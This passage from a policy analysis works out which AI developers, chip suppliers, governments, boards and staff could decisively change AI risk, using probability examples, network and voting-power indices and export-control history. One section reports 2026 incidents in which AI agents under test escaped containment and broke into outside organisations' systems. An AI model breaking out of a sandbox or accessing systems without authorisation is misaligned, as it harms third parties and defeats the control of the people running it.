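| After the five leaders halve their risk | 61.7% | 26.0% |
| After the other 45 halve their risk | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| If the five leaders had no risk at all | 59.7% | 4.4% |

Whether a few companies matter depends on how the risk is distributed among developers, so we can't judge this by counting companies. In a field of 50 developers with five leaders, perfect behavior by the leaders would barely help if the risk were spread evenly. If the risk were concentrated in the leaders, their perfect behavior would remove most of the danger, and a regulator could almost ignore everyone else.

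As in the three-developer example, how much one leader can lower the total risk also depends on how careful the others are. If a leader lowers its own risk by one percentage point, the total falls by 0.37 points in the even case and 0.63 points in the concentrated case.

### When failures are connected

The risks that different developers create are unlikely to be independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites a warning that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities. Of the papers it found linking the two fields, only six dealt with the safety of many systems together.

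If 50 developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63.6 per cent. If they all build on one open-weight model instead, and their only risk is a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw in it, that chance falls to 2 per cent, but a flaw would make all 50 fail together. The average number of failures is one in either case. The developer of the shared model becomes pivotal whatever its market share, because halving the chance of a flaw would halve the risk for all 50.

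If all the developers relied on the same mistaken safety test, adding more of them would not add independent judgement about whether to publish. Sharing the test would weaken the unilateralist's curse, but it would also make a mistake much harder to catch.

Developers can also affect one another's risk directly. A leader that cuts corners may push its rivals to do the same. One that admits a mistake, as both leading developers had reason to do in the summer of 2026, may lead rivals to look for mistakes of their own.

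### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards. The AI agents escaped the test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Security weaknesses at Hugging Face helped the agents, but OpenAI had chosen the test conditions and failed to contain its own models, so OpenAI was mainly responsible.

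The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test sessions. It found that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the test systems connected to the internet. Two of the organisations did not know about the incidents until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

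Anthropic said it was approaching the remedies as if it were solely responsible, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. It also said it had found no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. In most cases the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and the newest model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real one. This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that careless test arrangements were more to blame than disobedient models.

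These incidents are good evidence that some harms begin at the frontier. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that only OpenAI had, so no follower could have caused it. Frontier developers also run a great many tests, which gives them more opportunities for something to go wrong. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, if sessions were independent, a developer that ran 10,000 sessions would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one incident, while one that ran as many as Anthropic would have a 95 per cent chance. The true figures would differ because a faulty set-up can affect many sessions at once.

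The incidents are much weaker evidence that smaller developers are safe. We know about Anthropic's incidents because the company looked for them and published what it found, months after the first one. A small company that never reviews its tests would have nothing to report even if it had similar incidents. Anthropic also said that its models had used basic techniques, which less capable models might be able to use too.

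Neither company could have prevented all the incidents alone. More care at OpenAI would have spared Hugging Face but would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents in April. OpenAI's disclosure may have had a wider effect than its failure, because the disclosure prompted the review that uncovered Anthropic's incidents.

### Does the risk pass to smaller developers?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues against relying on the leading companies, because other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems. The open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox shows that this could happen. Several companies are only months behind the leaders, so a leading company's caution may only delay the harm.

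But a delay can be valuable if other people use it to prepare. Suppose two leading developers have a dangerous capability for six months before 18 others acquire it, and each developer that has it runs a 1 per cent chance per month of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 11 per cent in the first six months and 70 per cent in the next six, when there are 20 developers. If defenders use the first six months to cut each developer's monthly risk to a tenth, that offsets the tenfold rise in the number of developers, and the chance in the second six months stays at 11 per cent.

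Whether defenders can do that depends on the danger. Software companies can fix a security flaw in weeks, although users stay exposed until they get the fix, as in the Firefox case. For some other dangers, nobody may be able to prepare a fix in six months. Once smaller developers catch up, they matter more for those dangers than the leaders do, because there are more of them.

The leaders' most important decision in this example is whether to publish their weights. If either did so on the first day, all 20 developers would have the capability for the whole year. Even if the defenders still achieved their tenfold reduction after six months, the chance of a disaster would be 73 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if both leaders kept their weights private.

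## How can pivotal actors be identified?

Methods for identifying pivotal actors include mapping who influences whom, counting the coalitions that would fail without a particular member, and asking experts. These are better than listing the largest AI developers, which is easy but does not show whose behaviour would change the outcome. The methods often disagree because they measure different things, and none gives a useful ranking until someone has specified the danger and what the actors would have to do about it.

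### Ranking by capability or compute

Ranking actors by capability and by training compute is a sensible way to start identifying who matters most for accidents with the newest systems. The capability ranking shows who is likely to build a new and dangerous system first, and the compute ranking shows who has the resources to try. Anyone can draw up a rough version of either from public estimates.

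But both rankings measure each developer separately, and whether a developer is pivotal depends on what the others do. In the earlier example of three developers, the firm with 10 per cent of the market decided the outcome once the two larger firms were safe. The rankings also leave out suppliers and governments, and they can conflict, as when GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with apparently far less compute.

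### Position in a network

A map of influence links each actor to others. The links might stand for competition in the same market, shared investors, or researchers who move between firms. The simplest measure of an actor's importance is its number of links. In the race model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, each developer is linked to the rivals it races against. Some developers have far more rivals than others, much as some real companies compete in several markets and others in only a few.

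Counting links misses indirect influence. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proposed looking instead for the "key player", the one whose removal would most reduce the group's total activity. In their model, each player chooses how much effort to make, and makes more when the players it is linked to do the same. In an AI race, effort could be the speed of development, and removing a player would mean that one developer stops.

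The calculation starts by counting all the paths through the network that begin at a player, including roundabout ones. Each path's weight shrinks by a factor *a* for every link in it, so *a* measures how strongly neighbours affect each other. A path of no links, which just stays at the player, counts as 1. The total, *b*, is the player's Bonacich centrality, and in equilibrium its effort is proportional to *b*. The key player is the one with the highest value of

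*c* = *b*² / *m*,

where *m* is the part of *b* that comes from paths ending back at the same player. In the simplest version of the model, *c* is the fall in total effort when that player stops. It covers the player's own effort and the effort that the others were making because of it.

Ballester and colleagues illustrate this with 11 players. One of them, the bridge, connects two groups of five. The members of each group are all linked to one another, and the bridge is linked to two members of each group.

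| Player | Links | Effort (*a* = 0.1) | Fall if it stops (*a* = 0.1) | Effort (*a* = 0.2) | Fall if it stops (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Group member next to the bridge | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Any other group member | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The key player is one of the four with the most links when influence is weak, but it is the bridge when influence is strong, even though the bridge has fewer links and makes less effort. If the bridge stops, total effort falls from 91.7 to 50. Only 8.3 of that fall is the bridge's own effort, and the rest comes from the other ten players, who reduce their effort because they have lost the connection between the groups.

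The bridge ranks first only narrowly, though. If one of its neighbours stops instead, total effort falls to 51.3, so a small mistake in the map could change which player ranks first. The method can also mislead anyone who uses it to pick two players one at a time. Removing the bridge and then the next best player leaves total effort at 35, but the best pair to remove is one of the bridge's neighbours from each group, which leaves it at 24.

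The bigger difficulty for AI is that nobody has a reliable map of influence among developers, let alone an estimate of *a*. The model's main results also assume a fixed network, but if a leading developer stopped, its researchers and customers would go elsewhere, and the rivals who gained them might speed up. The key-player measure is still useful for showing that the busiest or best-connected developer may not matter most.

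### Voting power

Some remedies work only if enough developers take part, so they are rather like a vote. In an invented example, five developers, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of frontier compute, and a slowdown works only if developers holding at least 80 per cent of that compute join.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a coalition's success depends on each developer's participation. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* calculates it by listing every coalition large enough to succeed, marking the members each one needs to succeed, and counting each member's marks. A member's index is its share of all the marks. Here only four coalitions are large enough.

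| Coalition | Share of compute | Members it could not lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 100% | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 90% | A, B, C, D |
| A, B, C, E | 85% | A, B, C, E |
| A, B, D, E | 80% | A, B, D, E |

Of the 14 marks in the last column, A and B have four each and C, D and E have two each, so the indices are 4/14 for A and B and 2/14 for the others. The firm with 10 per cent of the compute has the same index as the firm with 20 per cent, because the slowdown can survive the absence of any one of C, D and E, but not of two. A and B have higher indices because each can veto the slowdown.

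If the requirement rises to 95 per cent, only a coalition of all five firms succeeds. Each firm then has a veto and an index of 1/5.

Lumen Learning gives a real example from the Scottish Parliament, where five parties had 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 votes, and 65 were enough to win. Their power indices are 9/27, 7/27, 5/27, 3/27 and 3/27, so the party with two votes had as much power as the party with 16.

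Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea that power differs from size to Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover point out that he had no real grounds for complaint, because the power of the 13 blocs would have been almost exactly proportional to their size. Penrose later argued that, under majority voting, power comes to match size when there are many voters and none is very large. His proof was faulty, but the result holds in a wide range of cases. Size is therefore least reliable as a guide to power when there are few players, as at the frontier of AI.

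### Influence, or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover also separate influence over the result from the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect to win, two ideas that researchers had confused for decades. The Shapley–Shubik index, which dates from 1954, came from the second idea. If the developers join a coalition one at a time, a developer's index is the share of all possible orders in which it brings the total up to 80 per cent. Five developers can join in 120 orders. A and B would each complete the coalition in 42 of them, and C, D and E in 12 each, which gives indices of 35 per cent for A and B and 10 per cent for each of the others.

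By this measure A and B are three and a half times as powerful as the others, but by the Banzhaf index they are only twice as powerful. The Banzhaf index suits a safety agreement better, because avoiding a disaster benefits everyone rather than producing a gain for the members to divide. The Shapley–Shubik index fits better if the question is how much each firm could demand in return for joining.

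Another weakness of shares of power is that a firm's share can rise even as the firm becomes decisive less often. When the requirement rises from 80 to 95 per cent, E goes from being decisive in two of the 16 possible combinations of the other firms' choices to being decisive in only one. Yet its Banzhaf index rises from 14 to 20 per cent, because A and B lose even more. Felsenthal and Machover make the same criticism of the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives a committee member the same value under unanimity as under majority rule.

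### Firms don't toss coins

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of the others' choices as equally likely, as though each developer tossed a coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption against US and European elections and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, those in a district with 100 times as many voters would each be a tenth as likely to cast the deciding vote. In the election data, they were roughly a hundredth as likely.

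Treating each choice as a coin toss is no more plausible for five companies than for an electorate. The next table shows the probability that each developer's choice decides whether the slowdown works if each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of joining, and if each has a 90 per cent chance.

| Compute required | Chance that each other firm joins | A or B is decisive | C, D or E is decisive |
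|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 87% | 15% |
| 95% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 66% |

A regulator who looked only at the index would not see how much an actor's importance depends on the requirement and on how likely the others are to join. With an 80 per cent requirement, A matters twice as much as E if the others are undecided and six times as much if they are likely to join. Raising the requirement to 95 per cent halves E's chance of being decisive if the others are undecided, but more than quadruples it if they are likely to join.

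Gelman and colleagues prefer to estimate voting power from real elections where the data exist. There is no comparable record of AI slowdowns, so estimates for AI would have to rely on forecasts of what each developer would do. The forecasts should also account for how one firm's decision affects another's, which the table ignores. If E would follow A into an agreement, A is more important than its own compute suggests.

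An index also averages over many possible situations, while the test for a pivotal actor starts from the present one. If A, B and C have already joined, they hold 75 per cent, and either D or E can complete the slowdown. If A has firmly refused, the other four hold only 70 per cent, and none of them can complete the slowdown without persuading A to join.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as a company's culture or its relations with government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of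 actor from 1 to 5 on their responsibility for addressing it and their vulnerability to it.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) similar scores for most risks. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, with median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. They rated infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, as the least vulnerable, with a median score of 2 for most risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

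The responsibility scores measure something broader than how pivotal an actor is. The experts gave a single rating that combined whether an actor ought to act, whether it had the skills and resources to act, and how far it contributed to the harm. An actor could therefore score highly because it had a duty to act, even if its action would change little. As the study acknowledges, the experts were not asked separately who could act, who should act, and who "would be pivotal if they did act".

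This may matter most for infrastructure providers, who can halt developers whether or not experts think that is their job. The category also mixes suppliers of computing power with suppliers of data, and the two groups could have very different influence. One participant, writing about discrimination by AI systems, rated infrastructure providers as highly responsible because they control which models their customers can get and often what it costs to check those models for bias.

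The experts in the study rated kinds of actor rather than named companies, so their ratings can't show whether OpenAI matters more than a developer nine months behind. A larger panel might not settle who is responsible either, because disagreement about this is, according to the study, largely a matter of values. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few of the experts would have known about the leading developers' unreleased work.

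The actors most able to reduce a risk may have little to lose from it themselves, and so may not want to help. The vulnerability scores are useful for judging this.

To find pivotal actors, researchers would ask survey respondents a narrower question, such as how much the chance of a particular disaster would fall if a specific developer adopted a specific precaution. They could also ask how likely each developer is to join an agreement, and use the answers in place of the coin tosses in the voting calculation.

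### How the answer can go wrong

The lead in AI passes from one developer to another much faster than governments can write rules. A list of pivotal developers therefore needs a date, and a rule that will last for years should include a way to update the list.

Public rankings also leave out models that developers keep secret, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even a small amount of hidden computing power can change the result when a remedy has a sharp threshold. Suppose the figures in the example are wrong by one percentage point, and C really holds 21 per cent of the compute and A holds 29. The other four firms would then have 79 per cent without C, which is below the threshold, so C would have a veto. C's index would rise from 14 to 27 per cent, and E's would fall from 14 to 9 per cent.

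Overlooking a competitor can do more harm than getting a figure wrong. Suppose the five developers have 100 units of compute in total and everyone has overlooked a sixth, a fast follower with 30. The original five then hold only 77 per cent of the true total, and the slowdown fails even if they all join. The sixth firm has a veto, and B no longer does. Any overlooked firm with more than 25 units would defeat an agreement among the other five. It is therefore worth looking well beyond the current leaders before deciding who has to take part.

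### Choosing the remedy before the ranking

An accurate ranking can also be the wrong one to use, because the same five developers have quite different amounts of power depending on what they are supposed to do.

| Remedy | Who has to take part | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down a race | Firms with 80% of compute | 4/14 | 4/14 | 2/14 | 2/14 | 2/14 |
| Keep dangerous weights private | All five, if all have similar models | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
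| Develop an expensive safety method | A or B, if only they can afford it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same actor can be irrelevant to safety research and indispensable to keeping model weights private. The first step in identifying pivotal actors is therefore to state the risk precisely, such as an accident with a new system or the misuse of published weights. The second is to choose a remedy, and the third is to work out which combinations of actors could make it succeed, including any suppliers or governments that could take part or obstruct it. It makes sense to rank the actors only after these steps, using their current positions and the best available estimates of how they would react to one another.

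For the slowdown, these steps give a coalition of A, B and any two of the other three firms. If A, B and D, which together hold 70 per cent of the compute, have already agreed, either C or E can complete the coalition. The best firm to approach next is whichever of those two is easier to persuade, even if it is the smallest of the five.

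## Which suppliers, governments and insiders can stop a leading developer?

The US government can take a leading American developer's best models out of use within hours, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Chip suppliers would take much longer to stop a developer, because it keeps the chips it already has. A company's board or controlling founder can halt a project, but OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could not hold out against the company's staff and investors.

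### The chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can halt those who depend on it. The AI chip supply chain has several. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to make most leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

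| Supplier | Possible substitutes | When a refusal would start to hurt | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines that print chips) | None for the most advanced machines | After a year or more | Every chip designer |
| TSMC (manufacturing) | Samsung and Intel, for some chips | After several months | Every chip designer, or one that TSMC singled out |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (memory) | One another | After several months | Chip designers |
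| Nvidia (chip design) | AMD, and the chips that Google and Amazon design | After several months | Any developer it singled out |
| Cloud companies (rented computing power) | Rival clouds, or a developer's own data centres | Within hours | Any customer they singled out |

Chipmaking equipment is the stage of the AI supply chain with the fewest suppliers, but those suppliers are also the least able to target one developer. ASML sells its machines to factories that make chips for many developers, so it can't cut off OpenAI without cutting off the others too. Nvidia could refuse to sell to one developer, but that developer could get chips elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, already uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

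Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips would not stop it from building something dangerous later, because better methods would keep improving its models. It would, however, fall behind its rivals. Suppose several equally advanced developers share the same methods, which cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold a year. If one of them gets no new chips while its rivals' training compute grows fourfold a year, it falls about seven months further behind each year, because methods take that long to make up for a fourfold difference in compute. If methods improve only threefold a year, it falls 15 months further behind each year.

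None of these suppliers has an obvious reason to cut off a leading developer. Nvidia, for example, would lose a large customer, and it has invested in several of the developers it supplies. A supplier is more likely to cut off a developer because a government orders it to.

### Cloud companies and investors

A cloud company can stop a developer faster than a chipmaker can, because it can switch off computing power the developer is already using, while a chipmaker can only refuse to sell more chips. A developer that relied on one cloud company could lose a training run in an afternoon and might need months to find as much capacity elsewhere. The leading developers have reduced this risk by using several clouds and building their own data centres. The cloud companies also have a financial reason not to cut them off, since Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of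 OpenAI.

Amazon had a part in shutting down Anthropic's best models without cutting off any computing power. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the US government acted in June 2026 after Amazon found what it considered a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. A large supplier and investor can examine a developer's products closely, and governments listen to it.

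Investors can decline to pay for the next model, but a developer with growing sales or other backers can carry on without them. Anthropic became less dependent on any single backer in November 2026, when it went public in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* called the biggest initial offering in history. Two weeks later Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model, and its shares rose more than 10 per cent that day. The shares had fallen the week before, so the rise may have had other causes, but there is no sign that investors punished the delay.

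### Export controls on China

US export controls are the best evidence of what a chokepoint can do. In 2020 American rules made TSMC stop producing chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Three years later Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that had probably made it on ASML's older machines. The cut-off delayed Huawei by years and left it with worse chips than its rivals, but Huawei stayed in the market. The restriction on ASML's newest machines has worked better, because SMIC cannot buy them from anyone else.

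In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to all of China, but Chinese developers kept building AI models. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reported that in 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests indicated a gap of about two months. Each side has a reason to prefer its own figure. Neither figure shows how much the controls delayed Chinese developers, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

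The controls also had large gaps. In January 2026 the Trump administration was ready to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, one generation behind the best, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). China bought few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent is defending his government's policy, but his explanation is plausible. Each round of restrictions gives Chinese companies another reason to look for substitutes, so the same chokepoint may be less effective next time.

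Chinese companies could also rent the chips that they could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggested that it lacked that power. BIS (2026) restricted remote access in November without the bill, so its new rule could face a challenge in court.

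Under the rule, a supplier needs a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the training compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They would need more than 50 years to match the training compute of Grok 4. The limit is therefore tight enough to prevent frontier training in a single rented data centre, but a Chinese company could still run or adapt finished models there.

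The rule also covers some chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts using them for a large Chinese customer (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This gives the US government some control over chips after their sale, provided that data centres check who their customers really are.

### The chip bills

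Three bills before Congress would tighten the controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed but has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and comparable chips for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to track advanced chips or monitor their inventory abroad. Nvidia and others had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week of the agreement Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install its tracking software.

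The Match Act targets the older ASML machines that SMIC depends on. As introduced, the bill gave allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States would act alone, by claiming authority over foreign goods that contain American technology (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). Analysts at Bernstein thought it could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level, partly because it would ban servicing machines already in China, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. These machines need regular maintenance, so a supplier that withdraws its engineers can do more harm than one that only stops selling. Congress has since softened the ban so that companies will be able to ask for US permission to service the machines.

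These measures are expensive for the suppliers. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. A supplier with government support can hold off restrictions for years, but it can lose that support quickly. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied against a chip bill, with White House support. In January 2026 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed another one. But by November White House officials had contributed text to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

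China also has chokepoints. At their September summit, the United States and China were still discussing American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). If Beijing retaliated against tighter chip controls by restricting these minerals, American industry would bear part of the cost.

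### What Washington can do to its own developers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order after 18 days.

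The episode shows how quickly the US government can act, but the order covered only access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order, saying that the flaws found through the supposed weakness were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order kept a product off the market without making anyone much safer.

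When the government lifted the order, it also gained commitments from Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with officials on the release of future ones, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to the practice but had good reason to comply, as it did, after seeing a rival's best models taken offline overnight.

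The US government could in principle slow all the leading American developers at once, which none of them can do, but it has refused. Before the September summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI down but said the authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In December, while the developers were carrying out their voluntary White House Accord, iDNES.cz (2026) reported that he still held that nobody could slow AI down. His main reason is competition with China, so the Chinese government's behaviour may matter even to developers it has no power over.

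### What Beijing can do to Chinese developers

The Chinese government can stop a company at least as abruptly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Under rules in force since 2023, companies may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory. But the state has other ways to influence a company, including its control over finance, licences and foreign deals. In 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

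Several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese government has most of its power over them before they are released. Keeping new models private would have a downside for China, because free models help Chinese companies, which are short of chips, win users abroad.

### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both in nearly the same words, but it called the subject AI while the White House called it "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government said when the channel would open or what would count as an incident.

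Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. A warning could be valuable then, because a government that mistook an accident for an attack might retaliate.

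Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it".

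These agreements don't let either government stop the other's developers. The agreements' value depends on whether they change what each government does at home. If the US refuses to slow down because it expects China to race ahead, reliable information about Chinese developers could weaken that reason, or strengthen it if the information is alarming.

### Other governments

The whole AI industry depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and any of these governments could block their exports. They have less freedom to approve a sale that Washington opposes, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain its technology. If the Netherlands banned ASML from exporting chipmaking machines to the factories that supply American developers, the ban would be slow to take effect, would cost ASML far more than losing its Chinese sales, and would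 probably bring American retaliation.

The European Union's power over developers comes from the size of its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from sale in the EU, and can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A developer that lost access to Europe could still train models and sell them elsewhere, so the EU is better able to influence a developer's behaviour than to stop it. Its influence would be strongest where a safety measure costs less than the European sales at stake, and where the developer finds it easier to use the same measure everywhere.

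Britain has a smaller market, but its AI Security Institute tests models before release. It worked on the safeguards of Fable 5, for example. The institute can't block a model, but it can report faults to someone who can. Governments that host data centres also have some power. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, which would help to reveal large training runs.

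### Boards and founders

A developer's board can dismiss its chief executive, and OpenAI's did so on 17 November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit whose mission came before investors' profits. Four of its six members voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Each of the four was pivotal, since three votes out of six would not have been a majority.

The four directors who fired Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, joined the employees in calling for Altman's return. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

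This does not prove that no board can restrain a frontier developer, because the directors were replacing a manager, not halting a dangerous model, and they explained very little to their staff. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. A board that stopped one project and published its evidence might keep more of its staff. It would still need enough of them to stay, because a rival with spare computing power could hire the team and continue the project.

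Some founders don't have to worry about their boards. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote or remove him. In a November 2026 essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of superintelligent AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", but he can change what Meta builds only while Zuckerberg agrees.

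Nvidia's chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a woman whose Singapore company US officials were investigating for export violations. He returned after 11 days, with Trump's help. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, led the company in the meantime and held its regular call with investors. Nvidia kept running without Huang, but 11 days are too few to show whether it would have followed a different strategy.

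### Staff

One employee's resignation rarely stops a developer. Anthropic kept working after Jacob Coxon left. Resignations can even make a company less careful if the people who leave are the ones who argued for caution. But staff can overrule a board when nearly all of them act together, as OpenAI's did in 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Stopping a project would take similar unity on a question that divides staff far more, although over a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a statement on pacing AI development.

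A small team of employees can sometimes stop a leading developer temporarily without support from the rest of the staff. If only a few people know how to run a large training system or test a model for dangerous abilities, their refusal to do that work could delay a release by weeks or months. The company would eventually replace them, so they would need to use the delay to persuade someone with more lasting power.

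Whether the pivotal actor is the firm or a person in it depends on what that person's replacement would do. Where rivals, investors and staff push in the same direction, a new chief executive would probably make much the same choices as the old one, so the firm is the better unit to study. The person matters more when a decision can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, or when a founder has enough votes to protect an unpopular choice. An employee with no authority can also be pivotal if they discover a hidden danger and tell a government that can act the same day.

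## What do models of an AI race say about the influence of a few developers?

In some models of an AI race, a few well-connected developers can lead hundreds of others towards safety. This happens only if developers copy whichever rival earns most, and if a developer earns more by having more rivals. Neither assumption fits a race among a handful of labs very well. In models of such a race, one careful lab makes much less difference than a rule that binds every lab.

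### A race with one winner

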